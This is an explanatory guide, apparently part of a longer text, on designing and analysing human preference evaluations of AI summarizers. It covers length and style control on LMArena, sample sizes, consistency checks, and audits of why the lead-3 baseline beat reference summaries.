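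The 53% is also less certain than the raw win rate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 66%, because it depends heavily on the 24 emails for which B wrote the longer summary. If A's summary had always been longer, A's advantage would have been indistinguishable from the advantage of length.

On Reddit posts, raters preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger human-feedback model to the reference summaries in about 70% of comparisons. Controlling for length lowered this to roughly 65%. The model had learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit, and raters rewarded it for this. Differences in length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised baseline of the same size.

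The formula assumes that extra length helps every system equally, but Stiennon and colleagues' data on news summaries suggest that it doesn't. Raters scored each summary from 1 to 7, and the researchers fitted a separate line of score against length for each system. An extra 100 characters went with an increase of 0.14 points for the references and 1.28 points for the smaller human-feedback model, so the content of the added text evidently matters.

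Estimates are also unreliable at lengths that a system rarely produces. The larger human-feedback model's news summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25, and scores rose by 0.87 per 100 characters. Extending that trend to 314 characters, the average for references, gives a score of about 6.5, higher than any system in the study achieved. But the standard deviation of the model's lengths was only 30 characters, so hardly any of its summaries were that long. The researchers used the same kind of adjustment to bring lead-3 down to the references' length.

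### Style control on Arena

Arena ranks hundreds of models by users' votes. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site as Chatbot Arena, looks for an explanation in length and markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists.

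The leaderboard already estimated each model's strength with a logistic regression on the votes. Style control adds to that regression the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each difference gets a weight, like the log ratio in the email example, and the style-controlled ranking uses the model strengths estimated after adjusting for these differences. Length had by far the largest weight.

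After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell below most of the leading models in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B moved up. These changes agreed with what many users had thought of the models, which is some evidence that the adjustment measures something real. The evidence isn't strong, because the researchers were trying to explain why the original ranking differed from users' opinions.

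In 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, made the style-controlled ranking the default for text, and it kept that default into 2026. Visitors can still view the ranking without style control. A model's default rank on the best-known preference leaderboard is therefore based on an estimate of how often it would win if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting, rather than on how often people chose it.

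Style control can only adjust for features it measures. As models became more emotionally expressive, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released an open-weight model, Llama 4 Maverick, and announced that it had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis.

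LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model optimized for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons so that people could read the answers, updated its policies, and added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

The 30-place gap can't safely be attributed to style alone, because few people outside Meta know how the two versions differed. The experimental version may also have followed instructions better or given more useful answers. Style control moved it only from second place to fifth, so length and markdown account for just a small part of the gap. The rest could come from tone, emojis and enthusiasm, which the method didn't yet cover, or from real differences in quality.

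Selection could also explain some of the gap. *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, by Reiter, summarizes research by Singh and colleagues, who found that large developers could test many versions privately on the site and publish only the best result. Some of those versions will do well by chance. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested in the months before the Llama 4 release. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a 30-place gap, but it makes the top score an overestimate.

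The reformatted-answer baseline described earlier could have helped separate these explanations. LMArena could have entered the public Maverick twice, once unchanged and once with a script that added emojis, headings and a cheerful opening line. The difference in rank would have shown how much these additions affected votes. The regression can only estimate this effect from answers that also differ in many other ways.

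### Is length a bias or wanted information?

Those who see length as a bias can point to cases where it outweighs correctness. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, crowd workers, experts and language models compared machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Raters who take shortcuts would be expected to judge this way, but a very short answer may also leave out something important, and some raters may have considered that worse than a factual error.

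The reasons people give for their preferences provide evidence on the other side. Xu and colleagues analyzed 50 written explanations from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's crowd workers. Experts treated completeness as decisive in 12 cases, compared with 6 for crowd workers. One expert preferred an answer about baldness because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes, while the other answer offered a single theory. Crowd workers were more likely to value conciseness, even when a short answer was incomplete. So the experts, who took up to half an hour over each question, had a reason to choose longer answers, while the crowd workers often had a reason not to. The two groups judged different questions, so the comparison is rough.

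Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, looked for the reasons behind votes that came without explanations. They scored long-form answers on nine qualities and used a logistic regression to predict which of two answers people had preferred. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors. But length was not one of the nine qualities, and a language model scored completeness. If that model tends to give longer answers higher completeness scores, some of the apparent effect of completeness could be an effect of length.

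Stiennon and colleagues had people rate coverage directly. Their human-feedback models beat the supervised baselines on accuracy, coherence and coverage, and improved most on coverage. Covering more of the important points usually takes more words, so controlling for length probably also removed some of the models' advantage from better coverage.

Length control cannot distinguish between these cases. Suppose A's summaries in the email example are longer because they give the customer's deadline for a reply, which B's leave out. Now suppose instead that A ends every summary with "The customer would appreciate your help with this matter." The votes and the lengths could be identical in both cases, and the regression would then give the same 53%. Discounting the extra length is right when it is padding, but when it is the deadline, the adjustment removes credit for information that made A more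 useful to the company's staff.

The same problem arises with formatting and tone. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow but would look strange in a letter of condolence, and a single weight for lists treats the two alike. Arena acknowledges that its analysis of sentiment control is observational and that a positive tone may correlate with better answers. If it does, controlling for tone will penalize good models.

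Controlling for length is most likely to discard real differences in quality when the task rewards coverage and the extra words give information the reader needs. It is safer when the extra words repeat what the answer has already said, or when raters don't face the time pressure that users do. A rater paid to compare two summaries reads both whatever their length, but an employee with 50 emails to get through might prefer the shorter one even if it leaves out a detail. In that situation, raters undervalue brevity, and controlling for length brings the result closer to what users want.

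Anyone who publishes a length-controlled win rate should also publish the raw win rate and the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. The choice between the two win rates hardly affects the conclusion if they are close, but if they are far apart, someone has to read the longer answers to find out what the extra words contain.

A company that knows what length it needs can avoid most of the length bias by setting a limit in the test. It could ask both models for summaries of 50 to 60 words and discard the few outside that range. A model that fits more of the important points into 60 words would then get full credit for them, and the company wouldn't have to estimate how people might have voted if the summaries were equally long.

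## Running the comparison: design, sample size and a worked example

Once the company has set a length limit, it can run the smallest useful design, in which raters compare model A, the staff's references and lead-3 two at a time, in all three pairings.

### Three pairs on the same inputs

Suppose raters compared lead-3 only with A, and lead-3 won. A might be a poor summarizer, or the raters might like copied sentences so much that the staff's summaries would have lost too. The company couldn't tell which without also comparing lead-3 with the references.

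If raters compared lead-3 only with the references, the company would have to rank A and lead-3 by their win rates against the references. In the earlier example, A beat the references in 70 of 100 comparisons and lead-3 beat them in 66. The four-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points. If the true win rates were 70% and 66%, the company would need about 2,100 votes in each of the two comparisons to detect the gap reliably. If the three win rates are consistent with each other, A should beat lead-3 about 54.6% of the time, and a direct comparison could detect that advantage with about 930 votes.

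The company could run the test as follows:

1. Draw emails at random from those that nobody used to train A or to write its prompt.
2. Collect a summary of each email from A, lead-3 and the staff, and apply the same length limit and formatting to all three.
3. Make three pairs from each email, toss a coin to decide which summary goes on the left, and record the result.
4. Hide the source of every summary, and give all raters the same instructions for every pair.
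5. Spread the pairs so that no rater sees the same email twice, since a second vote might depend on memories of the first.
6. Write down the number of votes, the treatment of ties and the planned analysis before collecting anything.

Alternatively, each rater could rank all three summaries of an email at once. This saves reading time, but the three results from one ranking are not independent.

Some raters should be new to the project, because A may be tuned to the habits of the raters whose votes it was trained on. The company can then calculate A's win rate over lead-3 separately for returning and new raters. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two groups takes about 390 votes from each.

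### Built-in checks from listening tests

Audio engineers have long included entries of known quality in their tests. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), an international standard first issued in 2001, describes a listening test called MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor". Listeners hear an original recording and score several unlabeled versions of it from 0 to 100. These include the output of the systems under test, the original, and two deliberately degraded copies, called anchors. One anchor lacks frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other lacks those above 7 kHz.

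The standard's reason for direct comparisons is the same as in the email example. Listeners who compare each system only with the original may miss differences between two systems, because both are much further from the original than from each other. MUSHRA therefore lets listeners switch freely among all the versions.

The organizers also use the hidden entries to check the listeners. They exclude anyone who scores the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the recordings, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. But if more than a quarter of listeners score that anchor above 90 on a particular recording, the standard attributes the high scores to the recording, because removing the high frequencies may not have damaged it much.

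A preference evaluation shouldn't copy the exclusion rule. In audio, the original is the target by definition, so a listener who hears no difference between it and a muffled copy has missed something. But nobody knows in advance that reference summaries are better than lead-3. If Ziegler and colleagues had excluded raters who preferred lead-3 to the references, they might have had few raters left and would have lost their most important finding. It would be safer to exclude raters based on the attention check described earlier, which uses an answer to a different request.

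The rule about recordings is more useful here. If most raters prefer lead-3 on a particular email, the company should check whether that email opens with a good summary of itself. ITU also warns that anchors can affect the results and should have flaws similar to those of the systems under test. Similarly, an obviously absurd text baseline reveals little about how raters choose between plausible summaries.

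Another check is to compare a system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test on two samples from the same model, where any difference must come from chance or the procedure. The company could have A summarize some emails twice, label the two sets at random, and enter them in the comparison as if they came from different models. If one set won 65% of several hundred comparisons, the most likely cause would be a fault in the test, such as a script that always put that set on the left.

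### How many comparisons to collect

The number of votes depends mainly on how small a difference the test should detect. Lee gives the standard approximation:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

Here n is the number of votes, excluding ties, and δ is the preference margin, the distance of the true win rate from 50%. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researcher will accept finding a difference when there is none. For the usual 5%, counting errors in both directions, it is 1.96. The value of z₂ depends on the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference of size δ. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

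| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |
| 65% | 87 | 117 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. If raters mark 10% of the pairs as ties, the company has to collect about 870 votes to get 785 that are not ties.

Many published evaluations are far too small to detect a 55% win rate. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues surveyed 117 rating-scale comparisons of systems from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer. With one vote per item, a preference evaluation of 100 items has 80% power only if the true win rate is at least 64%. For summarization, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that a human evaluation of 100 news articles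 has only about a 20% chance of detecting a small difference between two summarizers, and that using 500 articles raises this to about 50%.

Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. In a sample of 25 people, the result is significant only if at least 18, or 72%, choose the same system. Every significant result in favor of the preferred system therefore overstates the true 65%, and about 70% of samples this size give no significant result.

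Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes in a pilot study and putting the observed margin into the formula. In his example, a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies that the full test needs 731 votes for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 votes are enough, and if it is 50%, there is no preference to detect. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would matter in practice. If the company wouldn't pay for A unless it beat lead-3 at least 60% of the time, it can plan for 60% regardless of the pilot result.

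The three pairs don't need equal numbers of votes. In 2019, the tuned model and lead-3 each beat the references by so much that a few dozen articles would have been enough to detect the difference, but the comparison between the two was close. The company could therefore collect 800 votes on A against lead-3 and use a random 200 of the same emails for the other two pairs.

Testing three pairs also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that compares language models and can correct for this with Holm's method. Each pair's p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if raters had no preference on average. For three pairs, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. Once a pair misses its threshold, any pairs with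 larger p-values are also treated as not significant.

If A and lead-3 do not differ significantly, the company should look at the confidence interval. With 100 votes split evenly, the interval runs from 40% to 60%, so one system might still have a clear advantage. With 1,000 votes, it runs from 47% to 53%, and the company could reasonably treat the two as equivalent if it had decided in advance to ignore anything between 45% and 55%.

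### More votes on each input, or more inputs

If three raters judge each email and each vote independently goes to A with probability p, the majority goes to A with probability 3p² − 2p³. A 55% share of votes becomes a 57.5% majority win rate, and 60% becomes 65%. This larger margin means that detecting the 55% preference takes about 350 emails instead of 785. But three raters read each email, so the number of votes rises from 785 to about 1,050.

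Majority voting also makes win rates look more decisive. A system that gets 90% of individual votes wins about 97% of majorities under the same assumption. Anyone who compares win rates from different studies should check whether each rate is based on individual votes or majorities.

In practice, raters' votes on the same email are not independent in this way, because one summary may be plainly better, so extra votes add less information. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a similar case for models that answer the same question several times, and the same arithmetic applies to raters. Suppose the probability that a rater chooses A varies evenly from 0 to 1 across emails. Averaging three votes per email then reduces the variance of A's estimated win rate by 44%. Collecting the same number of votes from three times as many emails, with one vote each, reduces it by 67%,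 and no number of extra votes on the original emails could reduce it further than that.

If the company collects several votes per email, it shouldn't treat them as independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for results from the same source tending to be similar. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Several emails from one conversation would raise the same problem.

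*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) seems to give the opposite advice. In its simulated evaluations, based on ratings of how toxic or offensive a text is, as many as 100 ratings per item could be a better use of a fixed budget than more items. But its test measures how closely a model matches people's ratings of each item, so it needs an accurate average for every item, whereas a preference evaluation only needs an accurate average over all emails. More votes per email are still worthwhile if emails are scarce or if the company wants to know which emails divide its raters.

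The number of different raters also matters. Three people could cast all 785 votes, but the result would mostly reflect those three people's preferences. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for how each rater behaved across items, the estimated p-values rose, so apparent differences became less certain. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of speech systems in Indian languages, reached a stable ranking with about 200 raters for five systems and 100 for seven, though small gaps between neighboring systems remained uncertain. These figures are not a rule for comparing three text systems, but they suggest using many more than three raters.

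### The 2019 loss to lead-3

With 1,024 articles per pair, the 2019 summarization test had nearly 90% power to detect a 55% win rate. On Reddit posts, the tuned model won 45% of its comparisons with lead-3. The standard error is the square root of 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,024, or 1.55 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 48%. The same calculation for news, where the model won 40%, gives 37% to 43%.

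Both intervals lie below 50%, and rounding in the published figures could move them by only half a point. An unlucky draw of articles is therefore a poor explanation for the model's loss. But the intervals do not account for the possibility that different raters might have voted differently, or that repeating the same training procedure might have produced a better or worse model.

Ziegler and colleagues considered the second source, variation between training runs, the largest. They left error bars off a chart of their results because they had no estimate of this variation, and repeating runs with human raters was expensive. Their main Reddit model lost to one trained on half as many choices. More data should not make a model worse, so that loss may be mostly due to chance in training, yet it is as large as the loss to lead-3 on news.

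The results thus show that these two trained models, one for each dataset, did worse than lead-3 with these raters. They are weaker evidence that human-feedback training would usually have produced a model that lost to lead-3. To test that, the researchers would have had to train several models in the same way and compare each with lead-3. Only the training would need repeating, because lead-3 always gives the same summary of a given text.

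### Do the three win rates fit one scale?

With the three-way design, researchers can check whether the votes are consistent with a single scale of strength. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a strength score, and the difference between two systems' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second, or log(p / (1 − p)) if the first has win rate p. The standard reward model described earlier uses the same formula but scores each text instead of each system. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) notes, researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model assuming that all comparisons are independent.

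With three systems, we can estimate one win rate from the other two. On news, the tuned model beat the references 84% of the time, so its odds were 84 to 16, or 5.25. Lead-3 beat them 89% of the time, so its odds were 8.09. Dividing 8.09 by 5.25 gives odds of 1.54 for lead-3 against the tuned model, or a 61% win rate. The observed rate was 60%.

On Reddit posts, the win rates over the references were 96% and 97%, which imply that lead-3 should beat the model 57% of the time, and it won 55%. This agreement means less because odds change quickly near 100%. Before rounding, the 96% could have been anywhere from 95.5% to 96.5%, and the 97% from 96.5% to 97.5%. Rounding alone could therefore put the implied rate anywhere from 50% to 65%.

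The next table repeats the calculation with two other opponents that both systems had in common, the supervised baseline and the combined model. The combined model first imitated the references and then learned from raters' choices.

| Common opponent | Lead-3's implied win rate over the tuned model, Reddit | Lead-3's implied win rate over the tuned model, news |
|---|---|---|
| References | 57% | 61% |
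| Supervised baseline | 50% | 67% |
| Combined model | 43% | 67% |
| Observed directly | 55% | 60% |

The fit is worse with these opponents. On Reddit, the tuned model beat the combined model 80% of the time and lead-3 beat it 75% of the time, so the tuned model should have beaten lead-3, but it lost. The gap between lead-3's implied win rate of 43% and its observed 55% is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance in the votes. The two mismatches on news are about two standard errors each. The one based on the supervised baseline is also doubtful because lead-3's published results against that baseline may contain an error.

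A single scale therefore describes the comparisons with the references well but not the whole table. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that a single scale can fail when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, raters might have chosen between the tuned model and the combined model mainly on accuracy, and between two copied summaries on which sentences each contained, though the win rates can't confirm this.

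A good fit wouldn't have proved that raters shared a criterion either. Suppose half the raters rank A first, lead-3 second and the references last, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every pair then splits 50 to 50, and the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly with three equal strengths. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a more general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. When preferences depend on something the model doesn't observe, such as who is voting, and pairs are drawn evenly, the fitted strengths rank the options by their average chance of winning, not by a standard that any one rater applied.

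Even if the raters did share a criterion, a good fit wouldn't show which one, because accuracy and the amount of copied text could each produce a single consistent scale. In the example of the two opposed halves, full rankings of all three summaries would reveal the split, which is a good reason to collect some rankings along with the pairs.

### Design errors and their traces

The company can find signs of many mistakes in a preference evaluation if it keeps every vote, along with the rater, the email, the time and the positions of the summaries.

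| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The script doesn't randomize the order | One system is on the left in most comparisons, and its win rate changes when it is on the right |
| The length limit differs between systems | One system's summaries are longer than the others' maximum or often stop mid-sentence |
| The writers of the references saw more text than the raters | The references lose more often when the script has shortened the source |
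| Raters guess | All win rates are close to 50%, and answers to a different request win often |
| A few raters cast most of the votes | Leaving out one rater changes the win rate by several points |
| The analysis treats related inputs as independent | The clustered standard error is much larger than the ordinary one |
| The system has learned the habits of its raters | It does better with the raters who trained it than with new ones |
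| Collection stops as soon as the result is significant | The number of votes differs from the plan, and the lead tends to shrink in a new sample |

The last error is easy to make in good faith, and ITU even allows organizers to stop adding listeners once a test reaches adequate statistical significance. But each check of the results is another chance to mistake noise for a difference. If A and lead-3 were equally good and the company checked ten times at regular intervals, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, it would declare a winner about 19% of the time instead of 5%. It can avoid this by fixing the number of votes in advance or using a stricter threshold for each check.

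## Finding out why the baseline won

If the votes pass these checks and lead-3 still beats the staff's summaries, there are three possible explanations: the raters took a shortcut, the staff's summaries are poor, or the first three sentences of an email make a good summary. The table shows what to expect from six further tests under each explanation.

| Test | Raters took a shortcut | The references are poor | The baseline is a good solution |
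|---|---|---|---|
| Experts judge the same pairs | They prefer the references | They prefer the baseline | They prefer the baseline |
| An auditor looks for errors and omissions | The references have few | The references have many | The baseline has few |
| Raters explain their choices | Their reasons are vague or mention the quick feature | They name real faults in the references | They name important points that the baseline covers |
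| Raters score each quality separately | The baseline leads on qualities that are quick to judge | The references score low on accuracy or coverage | The baseline scores high on coverage |
| New writers replace the references | The baseline still wins | The baseline loses | The contest is close |
| Raters judge without the source | The result stays the same, unless the shortcut is copying | References with factual errors do better | The baseline loses part of its lead |

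Some explanations predict the same result, so one test is seldom enough. For example, if experts also prefer lead-3, it is less likely that the original raters used a shortcut, but the company still doesn't know whether lead-3 is good or the staff's summaries are bad.

Experts should judge a random sample of all the pairs, not just those the baseline won. Suppose raters chose lead-3 on 66 emails out of 100, and experts disagree with the raters a quarter of the time, whichever summary the raters chose. If the experts see only those 66 emails, they will overturn about 17 choices and leave lead-3 with 49 wins. If they see all 100, they will also overturn about 9 of the other 34 choices, bringing lead-3 to 58 wins.

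### The 2020 rating process

Stiennon and colleagues ran several of these tests in their 2020 follow-up to the 2019 experiment that lead-3 had won. They believed the earlier raters had judged a different kind of quality from the one the researchers cared about, so they rebuilt the rating process.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Raters were paid by the hour, so they couldn't earn more by rushing, although the speed requirement still put some pressure on them to work quickly.

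Raters read each summary and wrote down how they understood it before seeing the Reddit post. Someone who has just read the post can fill gaps in a vague summary without noticing, so this step revealed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were.

Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers find disagreements and give feedback. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest raters. Most batches included comparisons between a supervised baseline and the references. A change in the baseline's win rate over time would probably have meant that the raters' standards had shifted, but the win rate stayed about the same.

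The researchers measured agreement on pairs of summaries from one small supervised model. The raw percentages aren't comparable because raters chose from four summaries in 2019 and from two in 2020, so the last two rows of the table show how far agreement was above chance, as a share of the largest possible margin.

| Agreement on Reddit summaries | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 25% | 50% |
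| Two researchers | 60% | 73% |
| A rater and a researcher | 38% or 46% | 77% |
| Two researchers, above chance | 47% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher, above chance | 17% or 28% | 54% |

By this rough measure, the researchers agreed with each other equally often in both years, but raters agreed with the researchers much more often in 2020. The comparison is imperfect because the summaries differed and the 2020 figures leave out pairs on which someone had no preference. Across all the 2020 training data, raters and researchers agreed less often, about 73% of the time.

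High agreement doesn't prove that the raters were right. The researchers had used their own choices to train the raters and had selected raters who agreed, so the raters could have picked up the researchers' quirks too. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights or unclear criteria.

In a separate experiment, some raters made small edits to improve existing summaries, and a second group compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. The second group preferred the improved version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. Raters who simply picked the longer text would have rejected the shorter improvements. Length may still have influenced them, although the edits that added text may also have been bigger improvements.

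### Lead-3 against the news references

Lead-3 won again on news despite the new process. The raters scored summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The table includes T5, a Google language model trained to imitate the dataset's references, and the larger of the two human-feedback models, which had learned only from Reddit posts.

| Summary | Average length in characters | Average score |
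|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 |
| References | 314 | 5.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues' supervised news model | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-feedback model | 175 | 5.25 |

Lead-3 outscored every model in the test. The references' choppy style is unlikely to be the main reason they lost, because the researchers told raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences flowed. They did this to avoid penalizing the references, which the news sites had published as bullet points.

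Length explains part of the result. Lead-3's summaries averaged 161 characters more than the references, and its scores rose by 0.34 points per 100 characters. Adjusting for the extra length lowers its score by 0.55 points to 5.68, which is 0.14 above the references. T5's summaries were about as long as the references, so T5 scores higher than lead-3 after the adjustment.

The size of the correction depends on which summaries one adjusts. The references' scores rose by only 0.14 points per 100 characters, so lengthening them to match lead-3 would raise their score to about 5.77, still 0.46 below lead-3. Even if the two tied, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, a model that imitated the references perfectly would do no better than copying the article's first three sentences.

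The researchers then checked whether the raters had made a mistake. Raters had scored lead-3 at least three points above the reference in 20 of 143 cases, and at least three points below it in only 7. The researchers read the raters' explanations for the 20 cases and found that the explanations made sense. Thirteen of the references omitted a key point of the article and ten added information that the article did not contain, so at least three did both.

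Both faults probably come from how the news sites used these highlights. Editors wrote them for readers who had already seen the headline, so the highlights didn't need to repeat it. The dataset leaves the headlines out, so a rater who sees only the article and the highlights will notice that the main point is missing.

These 20 cases account for much of lead-3's advantage. Without them, its 0.69-point lead over the references would shrink by about 0.5 points. But removing only the losing side's worst defeats shrinks the gap in any comparison. If the 143 cases had the same average gap as the whole test, removing the seven strong results in the other direction as well would leave lead-3 ahead by roughly 0.4 points. So raters also seem to have mildly preferred lead-3 on many other articles, perhaps because it was longer.

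The audit would be stronger with a control group. Stiennon and colleagues counted faults only in references that had lost badly. If references that beat lead-3 omitted key points just as often, omissions would not explain the losses. The company could have someone check 20 emails where lead-3 won and 20 where it lost, without telling them which were which. The auditor should look for faults in both summaries, because lead-3 can also miss a key point late in the email.

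The headline explanation is easy to test by showing raters the headline. The gap should narrow if the references lost because they relied on headlines, but change little if raters were rewarding copied sentences.

### Why the diagnosis changed

In 2019, the researchers suspected that raters were rewarding copied text. A year later, a team with many of the same members concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable and that treating the news highlights as reference summaries was "potentially problematic".

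The 2020 diagnosis has better support for news, because the researchers had the raters' reasons and counted the references' faults. It also fits the expert ratings in SummEval. But it doesn't show that the 2019 raters judged well. A rater who selects whatever is copied and a rater who notices a missing key point will often choose the same summary, and nobody asked the new raters to judge the old pairs.

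The Reddit results changed more. In 2019, lead-3 beat the posters' own summaries on 97% of posts, whereas in 2020 simple copying did poorly there. Better raters are one possible reason. Another is better references, since the researchers had filtered the data and removed every reference shorter than 24 tokens, which excluded ones like "Emma music gud yes very love magic". Because the raters and references changed at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

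Researchers can use reward models to look for shortcuts by scoring invented texts, without collecting new votes. The two reward models trained on the 2020 votes scored the Reddit references higher than lead-3 on 63% and 56% of posts, which suggests that those votes did not strongly favor copying. But the larger model scored a post's title repeated twice higher than the title alone 42% of the time. Such a result can come from the raters' habits or the model's mistakes, so it is a reason to test the same texts on people.

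### Checking facts that the source doesn't contain

Ten of the audited references added information that may well have been true, since journalists wrote it. But a rater who has only the article can't confirm it and may reasonably treat it as made up. An accuracy audit therefore needs to separate statements that contradict the source from statements that go beyond it.

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, made this distinction after finding that people preferred language models' summaries to references on all five tasks tested. For each task, annotators counted the sentences that the source did not support in 50 references and 50 GPT-4 summaries. The table gives the two tasks with the largest differences. The number of contradictions is approximate because the published figures give only the percentage of errors of each kind.

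| Task | GPT-4, all errors | GPT-4, contradictions | References, all errors | References, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing several news articles | 5 | 3 | 62 | 17 |
| Describing computer code | 9 | 6 | 46 | 5 |

For code, almost the entire difference comes from added information. A programmer who describes a function may know its purpose even if the code doesn't show it, so some of these 46 "errors" could be useful. The news references would look worse than GPT-4's summaries even if all the additions were true, because they also contradict their sources more often.

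Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, measured how much fact-checking scores depend on the evidence used. One of their datasets pairs research papers with news articles that explain them to general readers. Automatic fact-checkers that could consult only the paper found support for 69% of the claims in the human-written references and 74% of those in summaries by five language models. When the fact-checkers could also search the web, the references scored higher than the summaries. On the other four datasets, the references scored higher even without web search.

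The fact-checkers ran on GPT-5.4, one of the five models under test, so their scores may contain that model's errors. The general problem is still easy to see in the company's case. An employee who knows from the customer's file that an order is late may say so in the summary, even if the email doesn't. If raters mark this down, the company can show them the file or tell staff to use only the email.

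### Commissioning new references

Replacing the references is a more direct way to find out whether they are at fault. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) did this in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, after crowd workers rated the references in CNN/Daily Mail and XSum below most of the automatic systems. They paid six freelance writers $4 per article to write summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The writers covered 50 articles from each dataset, with three writers per article.

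Crowd workers rated 100 of the new summaries on the same scales as before. Instruct Davinci, the best model in the study, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

| Summary | Accurate | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |

The ratings come from different rounds, but the gap between the old and new human summaries is too large to dismiss. Raters applied the same standards when they scored the original references poorly and the new human summaries well. A model's win over the original references was therefore weak evidence that it summarized better than people.

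Six people then compared the freelancers' summaries with Instruct Davinci's, which were nearly the same length. Overall they liked the two equally, but their agreement was barely above chance, at 0.07. Individual raters had stable preferences but differed on which summaries they preferred, so the even split doesn't mean that each rater found the two equally good.

One rater, who had also written some of the summaries, mostly paraphrased when writing but chose the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though they contained much more copied text. Passages copied from the article averaged 12 words in the model's summaries and two in the freelancers'. Even someone who takes the trouble to paraphrase can therefore prefer copied text, so the preference is not always a shortcut taken by hurried raters.

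Zhang and colleagues did not include lead-3 or any other trivial baseline, so we don't know whether the new references would have beaten it. They probably would have, since most human summarizers beat the article's opening at DUC. The researchers published the freelancers' summaries, so anyone who wanted to add lead-3 to the comparison would only have to pay for the votes.

Liu and colleagues also collected new human summaries, but they did so because the models they tested might have seen the existing references in training. Raters had ranked those references above summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers then had 81 people write 120 new summaries without using AI, with up to two hours for each.

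The new summaries outscored the models by slightly more than the old references did. On every dataset, the lead grew by 0.03 to 0.09 points on a five-point scale for both informativeness and faithfulness to the source. With only 24 summaries per dataset, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all ten were in the same direction.

These references therefore seem to have been sound, unlike the news highlights in the earlier studies. They include editors' synopses of Chinese novels and official summaries of European Union laws. The study doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because human references vary widely in quality, and the models and tasks also differed.

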